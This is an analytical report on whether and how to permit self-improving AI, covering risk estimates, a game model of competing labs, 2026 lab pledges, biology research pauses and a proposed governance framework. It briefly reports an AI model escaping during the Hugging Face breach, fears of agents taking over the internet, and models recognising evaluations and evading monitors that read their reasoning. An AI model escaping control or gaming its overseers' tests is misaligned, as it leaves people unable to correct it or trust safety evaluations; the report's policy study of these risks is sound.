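Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived. For one collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, they estimated the risk from strange matter at below two in a billion per year. But their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the argument was meant to measure.

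The argument overlooked the fact that people can observe only a world in which their own planet has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

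Ord and colleagues wrote when the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start. They supposed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume such a low figure and wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

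According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, which runs the collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong, such a low estimate is hardly more reassuring than a less extreme one. Independent arguments help more, because all of them would have to fail before the Earth was at risk. The collider's physicists also argued that black holes would evaporate and that, even if they did not, the danger would already have been evident from dense stars.

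Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the risks cancel out. Self-designing AI is different because researchers have described specific ways in which people could lose control of it.

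The correction matters most when a developer claims that the risk is very low. If a safety case estimates the risk at one in a million, there may still be a 5% chance that the case is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk would then be about 0.5%, which is low enough if L is 10 but five times too high if L is 1,000. If the original estimate were 10%, the same flaw would not change the overall risk.

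Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong also reduces extremely high estimates. Someone might argue that self-designing AI has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. If there is a 20% chance that this argument is wrong, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk falls to about 82%. That is still far too high to go ahead under most of the rules above.

Models of delay can be wrong as well. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. The post was corrected in August 2025 because its code had returned solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause was best in certain cases. A policymaker relying on the original table might have rejected a useful pause.

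### Three outcomes without agreed odds

People do not agree on which catastrophe they are estimating for self-designing AI. Conitzer distinguishes the three outcomes described earlier, which could follow if the process does not stall: a much stronger version of today's AI, AI that acts in the physical world, and AI beyond human understanding. He gives no probabilities for them and is not sure that anyone has thought hard about which is most likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that slow processes such as drug trials and elections will still set the pace of most people's lives. Conitzer thinks this describes something milder than the third outcome, and perhaps milder than the second.

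Whether people favour going ahead can depend on how likely they think these outcomes are. The table below uses invented numbers for two people who agree on how dangerous each outcome would be and disagree only on how likely it is.

| Outcome if self-improvement takes off | Chance of catastrophe in that case | One person's odds | Another person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger version of today's AI | 1% | 80% | 40% |
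| AI that acts in the physical world | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| AI beyond human understanding | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | | 4.8% | 18.4% |

If L is 10, the limit is about 9%, so one of them would go ahead and the other would not. More data about today's models might not settle their disagreement, because both could accept the same test results and still expect different things from later models.

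The outcomes also require different preparations. Stronger computer security would help against a more powerful version of today's AI, but much less against AI that people could not understand. A delay of a year or two might be enough to improve security.

In that case, it might be impossible even to say what B and L are. Conitzer compares people to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it cannot give a useful opinion on the move, and even after moving it understands little of what happened. People in the dog's position could not tell whether the AI's decisions had made the world better by their own standards. Before anyone starts the process, Conitzer would like researchers to have a coherent way of thinking about which of these outcomes to expect.

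## Why competitors go ahead despite the danger

Several companies and at least two governments are choosing separately whether to build self-designing AI, whereas the rules for weighing benefits against catastrophe assume that a single decision-maker chooses for everyone. Each company and government has to consider what the others will do. A company may think self-designing AI is too dangerous and still build it because it expects a competitor to do so anyway.

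People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who would both do better if both stayed silent but each have a reason to betray the other. Conitzer heard this comparison at the FAR.AI event where his working group tried to list conditions for recursive self-improvement. Others there disputed it, so he built a simple mathematical model to find out when it is accurate.

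### A game for two companies

In the model, two companies each decide whether to run a self-improvement loop. Running one brings its owner a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to each company. If both companies run a loop and the damage adds up, each suffers 2*r*. The first entry in each cell is the result for company A, and the second is for company B.

| | B runs the loop | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
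| A runs the loop | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A refrains | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Suppose the benefit is worth $10 billion and *r* is 0.75, so each loop does $7.5 billion of expected damage to each company. If B refrains, A gains $2.5 billion by running its loop and nothing by refraining. If B runs its loop, A loses $5 billion by running its own and $7.5 billion by refraining. A therefore does better by running its loop whatever B does, which makes running it A's dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both run their loops and lose $5 billion each, although neither would have lost anything if both had refrained.

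This is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both companies run their loops and come out ahead. Above 1, a loop harms the company running it more than it helps, so each company does better not to run one, whatever the other does. Most people at the event thought *r* was well above 1. If they were right, and if the damage from each loop adds to the damage from the other, a company that understood the danger would stop without any agreement.

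### The flammable house

Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second loop adds no danger. This would be true if either every such loop ended in catastrophe or none did, no matter who ran it, and nobody knew which.

| | B runs the loop | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the loop | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| A refrains | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

There is now no Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of *r*. When *r* is below 1, both companies run their loops and gain, but when it is above 1, each does best by copying the other. If *r* is 1.5, for example, a company that runs its loop loses 0.5 whatever its rival does. A company that refrains loses nothing if its rival also refrains, but 1.5 if its rival goes ahead. It is therefore stable for both to refrain or for both to go ahead, because neither company can do better by changing its choice alone.

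Conitzer illustrates this with two people who rent separate apartments in the same house. The builders cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, but if the materials are flammable, a candle in either apartment will burn down the whole house. Neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone. But if one is already lighting candles, the other can't protect the house by going without, and might as well light them too.

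The tenants' situation seems crazy, and Conitzer's best explanation is that they got there gradually. They used to light tiny candles, which never gave off enough heat to start a fire. Then the shops began to sell only very large ones, and each tenant still expected the other to keep lighting candles. AI companies may similarly expect each other to push ahead with self-improvement because they have always pushed ahead with less dangerous methods.

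### Between the two extremes

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these extremes but does not work it out. In an extension that is not in his paper, two loops together do damage of (1 + *k*)r to each company, where *k* ranges from 0 to 1. The second loop adds no damage when *k* is 0 and as much as the first when *k* is 1.

The value of *k* depends on why loops fail. Suppose each of two loops has a 5% chance of causing the same catastrophe. If the companies make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one loop causes it is 9.75%, so *k* is 0.95. If both loops would fail because of the same flaw in a shared training method, the chance stays at 5% and *k* is 0.

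Comparing the payoffs as before gives four ranges:

| Danger of one loop | Range if *k* is 1/2 | What the companies do | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1/(1 + k) | Below 0.67 | Both run their loops and gain | Information about whether *r* is really so low |
| *r* from 1/(1 + k) to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Both run their loops and lose | Enforcement |
| *r* from 1 to 1/k | 1 to 2 | Each copies the other | Assurance |
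| *r* above 1/k | Above 2 | Both refrain | Information about the danger |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise to refrain, so a promise alone is not enough. Someone has to make running the loop less attractive, and in the $10 billion example, a reliable penalty of more than $2.5 billion would do that.

When each company copies the other, a promise can work if the companies have good reason to believe it. If *k* is 0, a company should refrain as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will go ahead is below 1 − 1/*r*. When *r* is 1.5, this threshold is one in three, so the company has to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back. When *r* is 10, the threshold is 90%, so a chance of just over 10% that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint. Inspections could give companies the confidence they need without any penalties.

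When the danger is above 1/k, a company that knows this will refrain even if its rival goes ahead. The remaining problem is that the company might not know how great the danger is.

### Beliefs, numbers and secrecy

In the model, both companies have the same *r*, but real developers disagree about it. Suppose two companies agree that a catastrophe would harm them ten times as much as running a loop would benefit them. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% and the other at 15%, so the first thinks *r* is 0.4 and the second thinks it is 1.5. If damage adds up, the optimistic company runs its loop and the pessimistic one refrains. The optimistic company doesn't think it faces a dilemma, so better evidence about the danger might change its mind more easily than an appeal to cooperate.

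Some companies may also have more to gain than others. A leader might gain 0.5 by extending its lead, while a follower gains 2 by catching up. If *r* is 1 and damage adds up, only the follower goes ahead. A penalty that would stop the leader might not stop the follower, and an agreement that freezes everyone's position would appeal much more to the leader.

More than two companies are also competing. Besides the frontier companies, Conitzer lists start-ups working on self-improvement, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. If five companies run loops and the damage adds up, each receives 1 − 5*r*. The Prisoner's Dilemma then begins at an *r* of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so between those values all five would end up worse off, although two companies alone would still gain.

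Having more players makes it more likely that one will go ahead with something dangerous, even if none of them is greedy. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. They imagined scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and reveals it at a conference. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, who is often mistaken.

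Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that it goes ahead is 10% with one developer, 41% with five who judge independently, and 88% with 20. The real figures would probably be lower, because developers who share evidence will make fewer independent mistakes. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than they would be if they relied only on their own judgement. Giving every party a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one can block a useful project.

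Companies may never face a single yes-or-no decision like the one in the game. Conitzer points out that people could create one by agreeing on a clear red line. Small steps can also help, because each company can hold back a little and see whether its rival does the same. A company that cheats early loses its rival's cooperation later. This works only if rivals can see each other's steps and no single step brings a decisive advantage.

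A self-improvement loop runs inside a company's own data centres, so rivals cannot easily see it. Two companies that would both prefer not to run one might do so anyway because each wrongly suspects the other of running one. Publishing more would help, but the published material, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted, could also show rivals how to go faster. Outside evaluators could instead confirm that a company is holding back.

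Finally, the two companies count only the damage to themselves. When *r* is 0.25, each company gains 0.5, but everyone else also bears some of the risk. Most Americans said in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll that safety mattered more than leadership, but only the companies make decisions in this game.

### What the companies said and did

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon more than 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

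Signatories of an open letter from frontier AI lab employees acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, OpenAI's Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

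A company's endorsement is weak evidence of its intentions, because a company that sincerely wants joint restraint and one that plans to race ahead both have reason to call for restraint. Whenever a second loop adds danger, a company is better off if its rival refrains, whatever it plans to do itself. The employees' signatures are somewhat better evidence of concern, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares and hurt their careers.

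In September, Dario Amodei (2026) himself argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought developers would have little use for the time, because the models were too weak for them to learn much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

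Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He considers the evaluators essential for checking whether anyone keeps a promise to slow down. Their checks would give each competitor assurance that the others were slowing down too. Some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles, so the common limits would need government support.

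Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. According to the article, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to slow self-design, because companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

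President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Mark Zuckerberg told companies to police themselves without forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Limits that keep companies in their current positions benefit the leader, so critics have reason to be suspicious even if the limits would also make people safer.

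Anthropic did not slow down while it waited for others to agree. METR's finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace covers the weeks around Amodei's appeal. The Indian Express reports that some AI safety researchers and commentators called the company's approach contradictory. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced a new model minutes later. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going until others agree, just as the owner of a fishing boat may want a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one. But an owner who did not care about the fish would also keep fishing, so Anthropic's behaviour does not show whether its appeal was sincere.

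Anthropic has since slowed its own development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, the company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead.

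Even this evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, which it described as protection against the theft of its model's weights. A company that cared only about its trade secrets might also have delayed.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI"). Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. He describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so the gap may partly reflect caution about an untested rule. But the game also predicts such a gap for a company that would accept more restraint if its rivals had to do the same.

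Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, replies that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that might itself fail, and that large companies could shape the rules to keep competitors out. A badly designed law could lead to both problems, but voluntary restraint leaves the decision to go ahead to the least cautious company, a problem close to the unilateralist's curse.

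### The talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. After a summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place during trade negotiations. The next was due in November.

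Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to use the channel to notify each other of incidents, not to negotiate comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share.

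An agreement to tell each other about accidents does not stop either government from going ahead, but it could teach both how dangerous the work is. If each learned of accidents in the other's laboratories, their estimates of *r* might rise and move closer together, which would make restraint more attractive to both. A working channel could also provide a basis for the inspections that assurance requires.

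Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the game, a follower in that position has a lot to gain by going ahead.

### Whether caution only hands the lead to others

Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This argument is sound if those states are certain to build it anyway and a second developer adds no danger, because pausing would then protect nobody.

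A company can rarely be so certain. At an *r* of 10, it would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival would go ahead even if the company itself held back, and holding back may make that less likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company that races because others are racing also gives them a reason to race. A second loop may also add its own danger. If *k* is 1/2 and *r* is above 2, a company should refrain even if its rival is certain to go ahead.

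Amodei's main reply is that careful developers can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If all the careful developers dropped out, the remaining ones might be more dangerous.

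But a careful company's loop runs alongside a careless company's loop rather than replacing it. The careful company's loop reduces the danger only if the company's influence and defensive tools outweigh the risk and extra speed the loop adds. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that this approach works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

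The argument from rivals also depends on how far ahead the cautious side is. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. If it delayed every new model by the full 90 days and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the lead would disappear after two to four models. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with people and older models during the wait. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate, and both support restricting China's access to advanced chips. Freedom Bunker notes that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Such a small gap makes a long series of delays harder to justify on Amodei's terms, though it does not show how long China would need to take the lead.

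But caution can be useful without lasting for years. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that companies can manage at least short delays on their own, despite what the signatories said about competitive pressure.

thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part, a question he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause are the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and neither would disappear if China agreed to stop. Someone who would refuse even a universal pause is not trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They think the danger is low enough to make going ahead worthwhile, and they have to defend that estimate without pointing to their rivals.

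## What a framework for the decision needs to contain

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, no longer thought it made sense for one company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article is very critical of Anthropic but accepts his reasoning. However, a promise protects nobody if a company drops it once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, so a framework for deciding about self-designing AI has to work even when people have strong reasons to ignore it.

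Dangerous biological research has stopped twice since the 1970s while people worked out the conditions for resuming it. One pause ended well, and people are still arguing about the other.

### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, and researchers appear to have complied.

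About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and journalists. The scientists decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The riskier experiments needed special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, had to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these decisions into guidelines. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their funding.

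Researchers then tested the danger directly and found in one experiment that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979 as such evidence accumulated, and in 1982 regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research.

Asilomar's critics object that scientists largely decided among themselves and kept biological weapons off the agenda. By contrast, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and asked a panel of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to hear both sides. The panel recommended letting the work resume with extra safeguards, and in 1977 the city agreed.

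The other pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread through the air among mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

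The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review by a federal panel. A project likely to create a potential pandemic virus had to meet eight conditions to receive funding. One was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

The panel did not settle the argument. It worked in private, and journalists revealed in 2019 that the government had approved two influenza projects. Few other projects reached the panel, because it received only those that a funding agency predicted would produce a more dangerous virus. After Covid-19 appeared, scientists and politicians disputed whether American-funded work in Wuhan should have gone to the panel. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025.

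The two cases ended differently partly because biologists could test whether engineered bacteria were dangerous without risking an epidemic, whereas nobody can safely test how far an enhanced influenza virus would spread among people. The self-designing AI systems that worry people most are more like the influenza virus in this respect.

The comparison with AI fails in other ways. In both cases the government could stop much of the work by withholding money, but AI companies raise their own. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's November share offering and private placement at up to $90.4 billion. Software also has no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. And AI models, unlike viruses, may behave differently because they are being tested. Anthropic admits in its prospectus, the document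 it had to publish before selling shares, that its models may notice when it is evaluating them and that this is "a significant limitation" on judging their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### The parts of a framework

The biological cases and the failures at AI companies suggest nine parts.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
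| A precise description of the act | A company gets approval for a research assistant and builds an automated laboratory |
| Benefits compared with those of safer alternatives | A cure that closely directed tools could also find counts in favour of self-design |
| A stated limit on tolerable risk | The company decides afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable |
| A standard of evidence and a burden of proof | Missing data counts as a sign of safety |
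| Independent checks with access | Outsiders see only the company's own summary |
| Small, reversible steps with stopping points | A fault spreads through several versions before anyone looks for it |
| A legitimate decision-maker | The people who profit decide for the people at risk |
| A rule for what to do if rivals go ahead | Safeguards disappear as soon as one competitor ignores them |
| Liability | The company keeps the gains and others pay for the damage |

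### Describing the act and its alternatives

When the FAR.AI working group tried to list conditions for recursive self-improvement, it soon found that it had to define the term. Conitzer recalls that members asked whether the term applies when people still carry out some of the steps, as already seems to be the case today. They also asked whether it applies when AI does everything except supply its own hardware and approve its own proposals. A permit for "recursive self-improvement" that didn't settle these questions could allow almost anything.

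A description of the autonomy an AI is allowed is better if it names things an inspector can observe. For example, a permit might let one model propose and test changes to its successor's training code for 30 days, using no more than 2% of the company's chips, with a person approving every change to the final training run. If the company wanted the model to choose its own research questions, it would have to apply again.

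Anthropic's policy uses a different kind of trigger, a threshold reached when AI-driven research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Because the threshold is defined by a result of using AI in research, the company may recognise that it has been reached only afterwards. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always spot an acceleration immediately and might miss one again. A measure of pace is useful as an alarm, but researchers cannot use it to determine which experiments need permission.

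The gain-of-function rules had the opposite weakness, since they required someone to predict the result of an experiment. A description based on access and computing power avoids both problems. It could still miss a small experiment that turned out to matter a great deal, so a framework also needs the alarm.

The 2017 condition about safer methods is also worth borrowing. In the earlier example, self-design had a benefit of 1, a loss of 10 and a 5% risk, which gave it an expected value of 0.45. Closely directed tools with a benefit of 0.8 and a 0.5% risk of the same loss would have an expected value of about 0.75. A company that compared self-design only with doing nothing would therefore choose the worse option. The company should have to show what self-design adds beyond directed tools, and a medical benefit should count only if directed tools could not deliver it nearly as soon.

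### Risk limits and the burden of proof

Other dangerous industries express risk in numbers, but AI companies mostly use words. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 per year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden tendency to act against people's intentions, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a tendency exists.

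Readers can interpret these words very differently. One might take them to mean a 2% chance of the hidden tendency and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a risk of 0.8%. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 90%, which leaves a risk of 0.01%, one eightieth as large. Whether the project is acceptable could depend on which reading is right.

Any risk estimate a company gave would be uncertain, but stating a risk limit beforehand would still help. The company would have to explain how its evidence supports an estimate below the limit, and everyone could see if it later raised the limit to fit a new model.

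The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, and METR's May 2026 review shows why. Anthropic had claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, answer choices that were too coarse, and question framing that made the results hard to trust. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

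METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed.

The report passes if critics have to prove that the model was dangerous, because nobody did. If the developer has to prove safety, the report fails and the company must try again. The second rule would have delayed Anthropic somewhat over a model that METR also considered low-risk. But some of the evidence needed to support the claim emerged only after the model's release, and if the model had been dangerous, the evidence of that might also have emerged only then.

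OpenAI has partly adopted the stricter rule. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest danger level for hacking, and it acted without waiting for proof. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that Astra was the first of OpenAI's models to trigger its toughest safeguards.

OpenAI had seen the other approach fail a month earlier, when one of its models escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing power those runs need. Because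 safety evidence is expensive, a company that does not have to produce it will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere.

The standard should say which kinds of evidence count. It should not require proof that nothing can go wrong, because no developer could provide it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A safety case for such a model therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as proof that it cannot reach the code that trains its successor.

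### Checks and stopping points

Evaluators need different access depending on what they are checking. They need the model and its test results to confirm that the model is safe enough. To confirm that a company is keeping a promise to hold back, they need schedules and logs that show which model did what work on which chips.

Anthropic's recent restraint is hard to verify from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company postponed it. They also cannot confirm that Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build later ones. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts. It could easily broaden the exemption because alignment research can also make models more capable. An evaluator with access to the computing logs could at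 least check what the model worked on during those two weeks.

Stopping points should come before mistakes become hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. For Astra, it introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

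For self-design, the review before internal use matters most, because a model can start to influence its successor once the company uses it internally. Many safety rules focus on release, which may be too late. If the company trains two more models before the first one reaches customers, a fault in the first may already have spread to the other two.

A review is a real stopping point only if the company has said beforehand what result would make it stop. Anthropic will extend the delay to its next model if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the delay, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but it has not told outsiders what would satisfy it. How reassuring those fixes are depends on how many problems remain.

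Financial commitments can also make a decision hard to reverse. Observer reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has made recursive self-improvement its core business plan and claims it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic could still switch off a dangerous model or use its chips for other work, but abandoning self-design would be much harder once it had promised investors a business built on it. The most useful time to stop may therefore be before a company signs such contracts.

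### Who decides, and who pays

The governance arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI can restrain a reckless manager, but they give no vote to the people outside the company who share the risk. Anthropic has thought more than most companies about who should control it, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect a majority of its board. But Observer reports that the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and that managers will run the company day to day. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

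A government has a better claim to decide, because voters can remove it. It could use a panel like the one in Cambridge to hear evidence and recommend conditions. Scientists on both sides argued in front of the residents there, which helped them judge the biology. A panel on self-designing AI would face a harder subject and would probably need to see confidential evidence. It would also represent only one country, so most people affected by a decision with worldwide consequences would still not have consented to it.

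Whoever decides also needs control over the rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case, from May 2025. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs for that level, before reaching the third. It then released a model under the third level without having defined the warning signs in detail. The company replied that it had revised the policy in 2024. A marked-up document on its website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it.

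Rules sometimes need to change, and Anthropic publishes more about its changes than the law requires of most companies. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a goal for testing its biological weapons safeguards three months early, after comparing an automated system with outsiders rewarded for finding weaknesses. The goal was measurable, but Anthropic set it, judged the result and retired it. A stronger rule would prevent a company from relaxing a safeguard for a model it was already training, and would require an outside body to approve changes.

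The framework must also deal with Kaplan's point about competitors. One answer is to let a company relax a safeguard if a rival has crossed the line, but only after an evaluator confirms this and the company shows that relaxing the safeguard would reduce the overall danger. Under a similar clause adopted in 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

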